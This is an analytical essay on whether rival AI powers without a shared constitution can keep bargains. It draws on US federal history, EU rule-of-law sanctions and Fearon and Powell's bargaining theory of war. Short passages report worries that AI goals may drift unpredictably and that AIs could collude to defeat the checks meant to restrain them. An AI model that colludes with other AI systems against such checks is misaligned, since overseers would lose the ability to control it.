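# Rival AI powers without a shared constitution or central guarantor

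## The comparison between a federation and rival AI powers

Artificial intelligence (AI) may give a few states and companies far more military, economic and political strength than anyone else. Researchers in AI governance, the study of how societies can steer the technology, therefore have to ask how such powers could coexist without one subduing the rest, and what would make them keep their agreements. Some writers look for a model in federations. The American states have competed for more than two centuries and fought one civil war, but the strong states have not taken over the weak ones.

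American states, however, compete under a common constitution that the federal government enforces. The United States and China share no constitution and have no government above them. This section defines a few terms, then examines how much of the federal model applies despite that difference.

### Terms

A federation is a political order in which member governments and a central government each hold powers that neither may abolish alone. In Germany, for example, Bavaria runs its own schools and police, while the federal government in Berlin runs the army. The members of a federation are the states inside it, but "member" can also mean a party to a bargain between rivals, such as a country that signs a treaty on fishing quotas. In that second sense, the word does not imply that a government has authority over the parties.

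A constitution is a set of shared rules about who may do what, who judges breaches and how the rules change. A tennis club has one in miniature: its statutes cover who may spend the club's money, which committee hears complaints and what majority can amend the statutes. (Some AI companies use the same word for a document that guides a model's behaviour, which is a different thing.)

A guarantor is a body both able and authorised to make every party to a bargain keep it. If a tenant stops paying rent, the landlord can go to court and the court can send a bailiff, so the court and bailiff together guarantee the lease. A cousin of the landlord who could collect the rent by force would not be a guarantor, because nobody has authorised him to do so, and neither would a mediator accepted by both sides, who has some authority but no means of collecting the rent.

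Anarchy is the absence of any authority above the parties. Two farmers who share a well in a valley without police or courts live in anarchy in this sense, even if they have taken turns at the pump for thirty years without a quarrel. Scholars of international relations use the word the same way to describe relations between states, without implying that states are always fighting.

### The powers at the end of 2026

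An AI-empowered power is a state or firm whose military, economic or political strength rests largely on advanced AI. At the end of 2026 the candidates are the United States, China and a handful of firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. The two states are candidates rather than clear cases because their strength still rests on a good deal besides AI, including nuclear weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic fit the definition better in one respect, because they have little business apart from AI, but they have no armies and each operates on the territory of a state with courts and police. People disagree about whether that state already serves as a guarantor between them.

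Governments already behave as if AI will change their rank. China's State Council published a national AI plan in 2017. In 2022 the United States passed the CHIPS and Science Act to support chip-making at home and tightened its controls on exports of advanced computing technology. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes the Chinese plan and the American act as industrial policy that casts AI as an engine of growth and geopolitical advantage, and the export controls as an attempt to limit what adversaries can compute. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris in 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. These facts are good evidence of what governments expect, but weaker evidence of how AI will change the balance between them.

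### The proponents' case

The fullest version of the federal comparison is in Allison Duettmann's *Gaming the Future* (2024), from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes work on AI, nanotechnology and other emerging technologies. The book revises one she first published online with Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson. She connects it with "d/acc", a school of thought that favours technologies that protect people without concentrating power. d/acc is associated with Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

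The argument starts from the difficulty of giving an AI good goals. People have long disagreed about values, and Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, adds that a non-human mind's goals may drift in ways nobody can forecast. For example, in evolutionary terms, caring for children is only a means to survival, yet most parents care about their children for the children's own sake. An AI's intermediate goals might likewise become ends in themselves. If so, a plan that depends on inspecting and approving every AI's goals is a poor one. Foresight would rather ensure that an AI, whatever it wants, can get it only by dealing with others on terms they accept. For instance, a drive to acquire resources does little harm if trade is the only way to acquire them.

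According to Foresight, the US Constitution gave each official the least power the job required and set the institutions against one another, deliberately giving up speed. The founders worried about government, as people now worry about AI, because they were building something much stronger than any citizen and its aims might not be the citizens' own. James Madison, one of the Constitution's main designers, described the difficulty as first enabling the government to control the governed and then obliging it to control itself. The founders aimed to avoid tyranny rather than to design the best possible government, and Foresight argues that designers of AI institutions should be equally modest.

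The blog Bayesian Investor, in a critical response to the book, reads it as claiming that a variety of AIs will let people "replicate" the Constitution's checks and balances. In the chapter's more cautious wording, precedents like the Constitution "can inspire" frameworks among ever more intelligent agents, which would go on renegotiating them. Foresight Institute also grants that designers of AI institutions have less to draw on than designers of human institutions, who could use knowledge of human nature and political history. On this account, the Constitution is a starting point, and the immediate task is to keep power spread among many holders until later, more intelligent minds can improve on the arrangement.

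Foresight adds the condition that each participant must be small relative to the rest. A small participant has reason to uphold the framework because it can then draw on everyone else's efforts. If one entity grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger, the shared expectation that everyone deals voluntarily can break down. The condition is plausible for a market of thousands of specialised AI services, but much less plausible for a world in which the United States, China and a few companies hold most of the advanced AI.

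The chapter also recommends studying Switzerland, postwar Germany, the Holy Roman Empire and the Peloponnesian League, an alliance of Greek cities led by Sparta, its strongest member. Anyone who wants to know whether checks can work without a central enforcer would have to separate these cases, because in some a neutral centre enforced the rules, while in others any enforcement came from the most powerful member.

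*The Digital Gorilla* reaches a federal design by a different argument. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that some AI systems are no longer just tools but actors in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. By their test, a thing is an actor when others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. It need not be conscious. For example, a bank that freezes a customer's account because a fraud-detection system has flagged it is responding to an actor. In the paper, the four actors contend over five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories they believe), authoritative and physical.

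To keep any one of the four from dominating, the paper goes back to the American founding. Thomas Jefferson wanted power spread out, for the sake of liberty. Alexander Hamilton wanted a strong centre, for fear that the union would fall apart. Madison's system built both wishes into one structure, and the paper proposes to do the same for AI with two layers of governance:

- A distributed layer leaves room for experiment and local choice. Communities could refuse an AI system after an assessment of its effects, public and open-source models would compete with private ones, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it.
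- A centralised layer guards against disaster. Independent bodies could demand documents and punish violations, companies that deploy AI would owe a duty of care to the people it affects, and some decisions, such as criminal sentences, would be off limits to AI altogether.

Authority would move between the layers as conditions change. The centre would temporarily take on more when AI advances quickly and threatens the whole system, and hand functions back when the rules grow rigid. An acknowledged risk is that in practice committees could multiply and decisions could stall. The proposed remedy is to make the central bodies lean and give them high authority.

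### Where the comparison breaks

Inside a federation, enforced rules limit competition. Texas and California compete hard for companies and workers, but the Constitution forbids Texas to tax Californian goods at the border or keep its own troops in peacetime unless Congress consents. Federal courts, backed by the federal government, can enforce these prohibitions. A state that competes badly loses jobs and tax revenue but keeps its territory and its right to govern itself. One member can therefore watch another grow rich without preparing for war, and checks between members don't endanger the members themselves.

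No shared constitution or central guarantor limits the contest between the United States and China. Either can impose tariffs or withhold chips, and the other can retaliate, but neither can take the dispute to a court whose ruling the loser would have to obey. Each has to consider that the other might use a lead in AI to make that lead permanent, whereas a member of a federation can rely on the central government to guard against this.

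*The Digital Gorilla*, by Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, assumes a government that rival AI powers do not share. It confines its proposals to liberal democracies with market economies, on the ground that federalism and checks and balances presuppose a structure of government capable of distributing power, and it leaves authoritarian and state-capitalist systems to a separate inquiry. Its design has a single actor called "the State", and its list of how each of the four actors can check the others (voting, litigation, antitrust, export bans and so on) includes no way for one state to check another. A body with the power to demand documents needs a government that will punish a refusal. The paper also attributes the durability of America's patchwork of institutions to a "shared constitutional project". Rival states have no such project, so the paper is best read as a proposal for what each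 AI power might do at home.

Foresight's version is more ambitious because it is meant to hold among agents that share no government, which makes it harder to enforce. Bayesian Investor writes that Foresight is hopeful so long as all interactions are voluntary, but that it is not obvious what would cause everyone to follow that rule. In the same post, Bayesian Investor also objects that the US Constitution works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude, and that AIs may be far better at it. Collusion would be a serious problem for a plan in which AIs check one another on humanity's behalf. Between rival states, the more pressing problem is too little cooperation, since the United States and China find it hard to agree on much.

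Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, another chapter of the book, rejects the idea of a world government, though it grants that the idea has some appeal when small groups may soon be able to build weapons capable of mass killing. Such a government would have to watch everyone who handles dangerous technology and have the force to stop them. That much power would attract people who want it for bad reasons, and honest officials would become targets for extortion or overthrow. Trying to set up the government might itself start a war, because states that feared subjection could decide to attack first. The chapter on AI makes the same argument about a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that no rival can challenge. If governments came to believe that an AI was about to give someone that position, they would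 have a motive to strike first, even if that AI were impossible to build.

Instead of a world government, Foresight suggests "active shields", networks of sensors and automated defences that would detect attacks and respond to them. The components would also monitor one another, so that if one went rogue the others could gather enough force to stop it. This works only if the rogue component is weaker than all the others combined, which is the earlier condition about size. Foresight does not claim that the system would be easy to build, and says that people should be "aghast" at the amount of surveillance involved. The two states most likely to run such a system are the United States and China, and Duettmann writes that checks on American power are decreasing and checks on Chinese power are near absent.

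Foresight's fear of a world government is one side of a more general problem, the guarantor dilemma. The parties need an enforcer strong enough to hold them to their bargain, but an enforcer that strong can also rule them.

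## How a federation binds its members

A federation gives its member governments agreed rules, with a judge to apply them, and backs the judgments with force. Because rules and force usually come together, people easily credit the rules with what the force achieved. The American states had shared rules for several years before they had a central government able to enforce them, and the European Union (EU) has courts and fines but no army, so their histories help to show what rules and force each contribute.

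### Constitutions, treaties and alliances

A treaty is an agreement between parties who remain independent. They may appoint a judge, but each party decides for itself whether to obey the judge's rulings, and most treaties let a party withdraw. An alliance is a treaty in which the parties promise to help one another against outsiders. Even a strong alliance lets each ally decide how much help to give. The North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, counts an attack on one ally as an attack on all, yet each ally takes only "such action as it deems necessary".

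A constitution creates bodies that can decide new questions and apply their decisions to members that voted against them. Members can usually amend the constitution itself without unanimous consent. Once Congress has proposed an amendment to the US Constitution, three quarters of the states can ratify it, and it then binds the other states as well.

Alexander Hamilton drew much the same line in 1787 in *The Insufficiency of the Present Confederation to Preserve the Union*, the fifteenth of the *Federalist* newspaper essays that he, James Madison and John Jay wrote in support of the new Constitution. He saw nothing absurd in a league of independent nations, provided that they settled its purposes and details in advance and accepted that it rested on good faith. He did not expect much of such leagues, because early in the eighteenth century the European powers had formed triple and quadruple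 alliances to keep the peace and had broken them almost at once. But he considered a league at least consistent, and objected to a union that claimed to govern its members with only the means of a league.

### A union that could only ask

He meant the existing union. Under the *Articles of Confederation*, in force from 1781, the thirteen states had joined in a "firm league of friendship". Each state had one vote in Congress, which had no power to tax. The union had no president and no general system of federal courts.

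When Congress needed money, it made a requisition, which in practice was a request. It fixed a total and divided it among the states by the value of their land and buildings, and each state legislature decided on the taxes to pay its share. Macmillan's textbook account, *Confederation and Taxation*, explains that leaving taxation to the states was consistent with a revolution Americans had fought against taxation by a body they did not elect. Congress raised soldiers the same way. Under Article IX, reprinted in Teaching American History's *Articles of Confederation*, it set the size of the army and asked each state for a quota, binding on paper, in proportion to its white population.

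In October 1781 Congress asked the states for $8 million, and by the start of 1784 they had paid less than $1.5 million. A request for about $3.8 million in August 1786 brought in almost nothing. The states did somewhat better at supplying soldiers. According to a year-by-year tally that Henry Knox, the secretary of war, gave Congress in 1790, the states supplied about 13,000 of the roughly 33,000 regular soldiers they owed in 1781, the year of the decisive victory at Yorktown.

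Hamilton argued that the states' payments to Congress fell in a spiral. Some states at first paid a little less than others, and those that had paid in full then asked why they should carry more than their share and cut back one after another. He also thought requisitions were hopeless as a method, because thirteen assemblies, meeting far apart and knowing little of the national situation, each had to approve every important measure. His account explains much of the record but probably not all of it, because several states were also deep in debt and short of coin. Massachusetts taxed its people heavily, partly to meet the requisitions, and in 1786 its indebted farmers rebelled.

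The states could amend the Articles to repair the system, but only if all thirteen agreed. Congress proposed to collect its own 5 per cent duty on imports. Rhode Island refused in 1782, and a second attempt failed a few years later because New York would agree only on its own conditions.

The Articles provided a kind of court for disputes between states, and in one case it worked without any power of enforcement. Connecticut and Pennsylvania both claimed the Wyoming Valley, in what is now north-eastern Pennsylvania, and in 1782 a special court set up under Article IX found unanimously for Pennsylvania. Connecticut accepted the ruling, although nobody could have forced it to. It lost no tax revenue, the war with Britain was not formally over, and it kept its claim to other land further west. Connecticut settlers in the valley had more to lose, and they went on fighting the Pennsylvanians for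 years. A court without force could settle a dispute between two governments that would rather lose than keep quarrelling, but it could do little for the people whose farms were at stake.

Madison wrote in private notes in April 1787 that a law needs a sanction and a government needs the means of coercion. The Confederation had neither, so he considered it only a treaty of commerce and alliance between independent states, despite its constitutional form. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution published the notes as *Vices of the Political System* (2024).

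### Why Hamilton wanted the union to govern people

Hamilton thought that giving Congress the power to punish states that did not pay would be a disaster. He argued that a law without a penalty is only advice, and that penalties can be inflicted only by courts or armies. A constable or two can carry out a court's sentence to fine or imprison a merchant, but enforcing a sentence against a state such as Virginia would take an army. If the union's laws address only state governments, every serious breach therefore leads to war or goes unpunished. Hamilton concluded that the union must extend its authority to "the persons of the citizens".

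Three days later, in *The Federalist 16*, Hamilton worked out what coercing states would involve. Without a large standing army, Congress could not use force at all, or could use it only by setting some states to fight others. Several states would probably default at once, leaving no single culprit to punish. A large state in default could find allies among its neighbours and perhaps abroad. The first use of force would mean civil war, and the victors might not stop at collecting the debt. If nobody used force, the union would waste away, which Hamilton thought was more likely and already happening. The University of Louisville's *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation*, a commentary on the essays, sums up the choice for any confederation as coercion or anarchy.

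When federal officers deal directly with citizens, a state has to act openly to resist. Under the Articles of Confederation, a legislature could defeat a measure by doing nothing while pleading poverty or delay. But if a federal collector takes a duty from an importer at the dock, the state has to pass a law against him or send men to stop him, and some of its own judges and voters will object. Hamilton expected few states to go that far.

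Hamilton's argument assumes that a defiant state government cannot win the support of most of its people. If it can, juries will not convict, witnesses will not testify, and the union again faces a whole state instead of a few lawbreakers. Hamilton admitted this limit, but answered that no form of government can always prevent a quarrel on that scale.

### What the 1787 Constitution changed

Five provisions of the new Constitution correspond closely to these complaints.

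- Taxation (Article I): Congress levies taxes and has its own officers collect them, so no state legislature stands between the treasury and the taxpayer.
- Supremacy (Article VI): federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it, and state judges must apply it. State officials swear an oath to support the Constitution.
- Federal courts (Article III): judges whom the states can neither pay nor dismiss hear cases under federal law, as well as disputes between states.
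- The guarantee clause (Article IV): the United States guarantees each state a republican form of government and protects it against invasion and, at its request, against domestic violence. Congress had lacked any power to help a state in this way. When the Massachusetts farmers rose, the state relied on a militia that private subscribers, many of them Boston merchants, paid for.
- The militia clause (Article I): Congress can provide for calling out the states' militias to execute federal law, suppress insurrections and repel invasions. It can also raise an army of its own.

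Taxation, supremacy and the courts let the union act directly on individuals. The guarantee and militia clauses cover cases where that is not enough. Many Americans feared that a central government with taxes and soldiers would absorb the states, and Madison replied in *The Federalist* 46 and 51 that the states and the rival branches of government would restrain it.

### Three tests

South Carolina's planters sold cotton abroad and bought manufactured goods, so they hated the tariffs of 1828 and 1832, which protected northern industry. In November 1832 a state convention set off the nullification crisis by declaring both tariffs void in South Carolina from the following February and threatening secession if the federal government used force. President Andrew Jackson denied that a state had any such right. He prepared to collect the duties directly from importers, as Hamilton had argued a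 federal government should. Customs officers would work from ships and harbour forts and take payment in cash before a cargo landed, so South Carolina could stop them only by attacking them. In March 1833 Congress passed a Force Act that authorised these arrangements and, if necessary, the use of troops. Jackson signed it on the same day as a new tariff that cut duties in stages over nine years.

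South Carolina withdrew its ordinance and then, as a last gesture, nullified the Force Act. We can't tell from this episode how much the threat of force achieved and how much the lower tariff did. No other southern state joined in, which also mattered because South Carolina would have had to fight alone.

Seven states left the Union in the winter of 1860–61, after the election of Abraham Lincoln, whose party opposed the spread of slavery. The outgoing president, James Buchanan, held that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to coerce a state into staying. Lincoln avoided the problem of coercion by denying that he was coercing states. After Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, he called out 75,000 militiamen against "combinations" of people too powerful for the courts to suppress.

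In legal theory the Union was acting against individuals, but the Civil War was fought between groups of states, as Hamilton had feared. After Lincoln called for troops, four more states seceded rather than help subdue those that had already left. More than 600,000 soldiers died. The regular army had about 16,000 men at the start, so the outcome depended on whether the loyal states would send troops. They did, and they had more than twice the population of the Confederacy. If fewer states had stayed loyal, the same constitutional clauses would probably not have saved the Union.

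By 1957 the federal government had far greater forces of its own. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, and a federal court had approved a plan to admit nine Black students to Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas. Governor Orval Faubus posted the state's National Guard at the school to keep them out. A federal judge ordered him to stop, and he withdrew the soldiers. When a mob gathered in their place, President Dwight Eisenhower sent about a thousand paratroopers. He also took the Arkansas National Guard into federal service and ordered it to protect the students. They went to class the next day.

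In 1958 Faubus closed the city's high schools for a year. Soldiers could do little about this, because it is harder to force a state to run a school than to remove a governor's soldiers from a school door. The schools reopened only after a federal court had struck down the state law he relied on and local voters had removed segregationists from the school board.

The relevant clauses were the same in 1957 as in 1861, but by 1957 the United States had more than two and a half million people under arms, and Arkansas had no prospect of allies willing to fight. Enforcement was easy because the guarantor was overwhelmingly stronger than the member. The same disparity creates the danger in the guarantor dilemma, and political scientists have since built formal models of how strong a federal centre can safely be.

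### The European Union, a legal order without an army

The EU is founded on treaties, and its members can leave, as Britain did in 2020. In other respects it resembles a constitutional order. The Court of Justice, its highest court, ruled in 1963 that a Dutch importer could rely on the founding treaty in a Dutch court to challenge a customs duty. A year later it ruled that EU law prevails over conflicting national law. So EU law applies directly to individuals, as Hamilton wanted federal law to, but national judges and officials do nearly all the enforcement. The EU has no army, and no police force that can arrest people on its own authority.

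If a government breaks EU law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take it to the Court of Justice, which can eventually fine it. If the government refuses to pay, the Commission deducts the fine from its EU grants. Hamilton believed that only an army could enforce such a judgment against a state, but deductions are usually enough in routine cases, at least for states that receive EU money. The system is weakest where a government takes control of its own country's judges, because those judges also apply EU law. Hungary under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026, and Poland under the Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, both gave the EU reason to fear this.

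The most serious sanction in the EU treaties is Article 7, which lets the other members suspend a state's vote. The Commission began that procedure against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament began it against Hungary in 2018. But a state can lose its vote only if every other national leader agrees that the breach is serious and persistent, and the Polish and Hungarian governments had promised to protect each other. The Hungarian case never got beyond its opening stage, according to tportal's *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac*, a Croatian report on the debate.

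Fines had mixed results. In October 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. In 2022 Poland replaced the chamber, but critics considered the new one only a partial fix. The fines totaled more than half a billion euros by the time they ended in 2023. In 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million plus €1 million a day over its treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary also refused to pay, and kept the policy while the Commission deducted the money.

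Withholding grants involved much larger sums. A 2020 regulation allows the EU to suspend funds where breaches of the rule of law threaten its budget, and the decision needs only a large majority of governments, weighted by population. In September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending 65 per cent of the funding for three programmes in Hungary, about €7.4 billion, over corruption in public contracts and weak rules on conflicts of interest. After three months of talks the governments reduced this to 55 per cent, or €6.3 billion, according to the Hungarian news report *Visszavonták a magyar feltételességi eljárást* (444, 2026). They also barred universities run by "public-interest" foundations from EU exchange and research programmes. Separately, the Commission withheld about €10 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund until Hungary met agreed conditions. By early 2024 it was also holding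 back up to €137 billion in recovery and regional money from Poland.

Poland and Hungary both got most of their EU money after voters replaced their governments. Donald Tusk's coalition took office in Poland in December 2023, and by the end of February 2024 the European Commission had cleared the way for the whole €137 billion, largely on the basis of a plan. Andrzej Duda, the president and an ally of the previous government, then held up bills to undo the changes to the courts, but the payments continued. In November 2026 the Commission announced Poland's final recovery payment of €12.7 billion, as ABC Color reported in *Bruselas entrega 10.000 millones a Hungría en único pago al país* (2026).

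In Hungary, Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in April 2026. According to Antena 3's Romanian report *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria*, he had promised during the campaign to recover the EU funds, and in May he agreed terms with the Commission for the release of €16.4 billion. His government joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget. It also strengthened the country's anti-corruption authority and widened judicial review of prosecutors' decisions, according to Infobae's *La UE desbloquea 4.200 millones a Hungría* (2026). On 13 October the governments lifted the 2022 measures and freed €4.2 billion. The other €2.1 billion or so that they had suspended was lost, because EU grants expire if a country cannot draw on them in time. In November the Commission found that Hungary had met 126 of 127 conditions for the recovery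 money. According to The Brussels Times's *Hungary's €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark*, the exception was a report on the effectiveness of tax rules, and a committee of national officials still had to give its opinion before payment. About €2 billion in other grants remained blocked over asylum, child-protection law and academic freedom, and the Article 7 case was still open.

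### What obedience without force depends on

Magyar's campaign promise is evidence that the freeze mattered to voters, though it does not show that the freeze decided the election. The timing is weaker evidence. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian member of the European Parliament, argued in the debate that tportal covered that Orbán had built his system on European funds and lost power soon after they stopped. But more than three years passed between the freeze and the election, and in December 2023 the Commission released about €10 billion of other funds to his government, on the eve of a summit at which he was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission said that Hungary had carried out the required judicial reforms, while many members of the Parliament saw the release as payment for his cooperation. At most, the EU made defiance expensive and left Hungarians to remove the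 government themselves.

Withholding money works only against a member that has something to lose and whose people can vote the government out. Hungary and Poland were among the largest recipients of EU money for their size, while France and Germany were not. When France and Germany both exceeded the EU's limit on budget deficits in 2003, the Commission wanted to move them a step closer to sanctions, but the other finance ministers would not back it. A rule that the centre enforces by withholding money binds weaker and poorer members more tightly than strong ones.

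The sanction also depends on the other members, because they vote on it. Two governments were enough to disable Article 7. The budget regulation worked because no single ally could block it, but the governments still softened the Commission's proposal, and some would now like to abolish the regulation. Tommaso Foti, Italy's minister for European affairs, said in September 2026 that any financial conditions tied to the rule of law were unacceptable in the EU's 2028–34 budget. Il Foglio's editorial *Funds released to Hungary* (2026) attacked that position.

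Inside each country, compliance depends on judges and officials who follow EU law even when their government doesn't want them to. Some Polish judges kept sending questions to the Court of Justice while facing disciplinary proceedings for their rulings. They gave the EU influence inside Poland that no outside inspector could have had. The EU would have found it much harder to change the behavior of a government with no independent judges left, or with a public that did not care about leaving the EU.

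Members of the EU also do not expect to fight one another. Poland could defy the court for years, and its neighbours could withhold its EU funds, without either side fearing an attack. Most members belong to NATO, where the United States supplies much of the strength, so an outside power has arguably served as a partial guarantor. The United States and China, by contrast, each plan for a possible war with the other, and neither depends on a common budget that the other could help cut off.

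## Bargains between rival states with no authority above them

### Anarchy

Any bargain between the United States and China has to hold under anarchy, the absence of a supreme authority over states. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made this condition central to the study of war. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he argued that under anarchy there is always a possibility that states will settle their conflicts by force, and that war occurs "because there is nothing to prevent it".

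States keep many of their promises despite that possibility. In 1959 twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases on the continent. The parties may inspect one another's stations but have no body that can punish a violator, and the ban held throughout the Cold War. In 1972 the American and Soviet governments agreed on rules for warships and aircraft that shadowed each other at sea, and officers from the two navies met regularly to review complaints. Such agreements are self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds them worth keeping even without a guarantor. A Soviet captain who cut across an American destroyer's bow had little to gain, and the Soviet navy could expect the same treatment soon afterward.

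Retaliation of this kind works only if the injured party can still retaliate. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without an effective sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to live in the same town for years does not deter either of them, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate. Rival AI powers could probably keep many small agreements, as the two navies did. Agreements are harder to keep when a single breach, or one side's lead, could leave the other unable to respond.

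### Why costly wars happen at all

Fearon thought anarchy alone explains much less than scholars usually assumed. No higher authority stops states from fighting, but fighting is expensive, so rivals should be able to find a settlement that both prefer. In his example, two players have to divide $100. If they can't agree, each may pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth $30 to each player ($50 on average, less the $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

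The same holds for states under broad conditions. Suppose state A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cause A and its rival B losses worth the fractions *c*A and *c*B of what is at stake. Both then prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. It exists because war destroys something the two sides could have divided, so an explanation of war has to include what kept them from dividing it.

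Fearon found two convincing answers, and one that he considered possible but less important.

- Private information: leaders know things about their own forces and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff.
- Commitment problems: both sides can see a good bargain, but one of them could not bind itself to keep its promise once breaking it paid.
- Indivisible issues: the thing in dispute, such as a throne, allows no compromise. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because states can usually pay each other or trade one issue for another.

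Bluffing makes honest warnings hard to believe. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering" from St Petersburg, and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Fearon proves more generally that if a state loses nothing by making a statement, it will say whatever wins it the best terms, regardless of its real intentions, so its rival learns nothing. Mobilising troops is more convincing, but it also makes war more likely.

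Sometimes a state can't reveal its military advantages without losing them. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about 50 percent if it struck at once. Japan had good intelligence on Russian weaknesses and a plan to exploit them. Proving this to the Russians might have won concessions, but it would also have ruined the plan.

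A commitment problem can cause war even when neither side is hiding anything. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a short account for general readers, describes a rising state that would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state that would like to accept. Both know the promise would be worthless once the rising state dominates. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

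### Powell's account

Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gave commitment problems a larger role in explaining war. If private information alone caused war, rivals would settle as they learned more about each other. But in the 1930s Britain made repeated concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became more willing to fight as that uncertainty fell. A few days before the war began, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted land in the East. Powell makes the same point about long civil wars, which continue even though each side knows well enough after several years what the other can do.

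In Powell's model, two parties divide benefits that arrive each period, and neither can commit to a future division. Either can use force to lock in an expected share, but force destroys some of the benefits, and the amount each could lock in changes over time. A party that is weak now but growing stronger has to promise its rival later benefits to keep it from fighting. It can credibly promise only what it would still want to give once it is strong. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down if, within one period, the amount the rising party can secure by force grows by more than the entire surplus that peace would preserve.

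He uses this condition to bring together several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately:

- In a preventive war, the declining side attacks before economic or military growth favours its rival.
- In a pre-emptive war, a state attacks because it would lose the advantage of surprise by waiting. If it holds back, it hands that advantage to its rival, so restraint is itself a shift in power.
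- Some concessions strengthen whoever receives them. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more.

Powell also treats indivisible issues as a commitment problem. Two claimants to one throne could draw lots, with the odds set to match their chances in a war, and avoid the losses of war. The obstacle is that nobody could make the loser accept the result.

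### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 1 per period forever. Both discount the future by a factor of 0.9, so a yield of 1 next period is worth 0.9 today, and the whole prize is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. A war reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner takes the whole prize. One side is rising in power. It would win a war today with probability 0.5, and a war in any later period with probability 0.8.

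If the declining side fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

If the declining side waits until next period, a war will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to it. Fearon assumes that the rising side dictates terms, so the rising side will then offer just enough to prevent a war, which is 0.1 of each yield, worth 1 in total. The most it can do to make up for this in advance is hand over the whole of today's yield, so waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Attacking now is worth more than that to the declining side, so it attacks, although the war destroys 2 of the 10 that the two could have shared.

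Let *q* be the rising side's chance of winning next period. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × (10 × (1 − *q*) − 1) = 9.1 − 9*q* to the declining side. Peace requires this to be at least 4, so *q* can be no more than 5.1 ÷ 9, or about 0.57. Peace therefore holds if the rise is no more than about 6.7 percentage points, and a larger rise leads to war.

The limit depends on who makes the offers. In Powell's model the declining side does, so it has to leave its rival only as much as the rival could get by fighting. If the rival's chance of winning rises to 0.8, that is 8 − 1 = 7, which leaves 3 for the declining side. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the declining side, still less than the 4 it would get by fighting now. Peace holds as long as the rival's chance of winning rises no higher than about 0.77.

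| Rising side's chance next period | Value of waiting if the rising side sets the terms | Value of waiting if the declining side sets them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.15 | 5.95 |
| 0.60 | 3.70 | 5.50 |
| 0.70 | 2.80 | 4.60 |
| 0.80 | 1.90 | 3.70 |

The declining side fights wherever the figure is below 4.

### What a guarantor would change

A guarantor could prevent this war by securing the declining side's future share, even if that share is less than half. If the rising side gives up today's yield and the guarantor secures the declining side a third of every later yield, waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4 to the declining side, the same as war. With a little more than a third, it does better by waiting. The rising side also gains, because the bargain is worth about 6 to it today and war is worth 4.

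The bargain becomes hard to enforce next period, when the rising side has its 0.8 chance of winning a war. Keeping the bargain is then worth about 6.7 to that side, while breaking it and demanding nine tenths of each yield is worth 9. The guarantor must therefore threaten it with a loss of more than 2.3, over twice the damage it would suffer in a war with its rival, and the threat must be believable to a state that would now win four wars out of five. A mediator or a monitoring office could not make a believable threat of that size.

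The parties have another option that needs a weaker guarantor or none. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to limit the sources of its own strength, or hand some of them over, to keep its rival from attacking. European powers sometimes did this by allowing their rivals matching gains, which they called compensation. A transfer of land or equipment takes effect at once, so the declining side need not trust a promise about later behaviour.

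### What AI may change

In the example, the speed of the shift matters more than its eventual size. If the rising side's chance of winning a war climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 in five steps of 0.06, the declining side never does better by fighting, because in each period the two can make a new bargain that matches the new odds. A period is roughly the time governments need to renegotiate. The first American–Soviet treaty limiting missile defences took about two and a half years to negotiate, while AI companies release stronger models several times a year. But military power probably changes more slowly than AI models do, since armed forces have to build equipment, test it and train people to use it. If they need a decade to turn better AI into better odds in a war, diplomats may have enough time to renegotiate.

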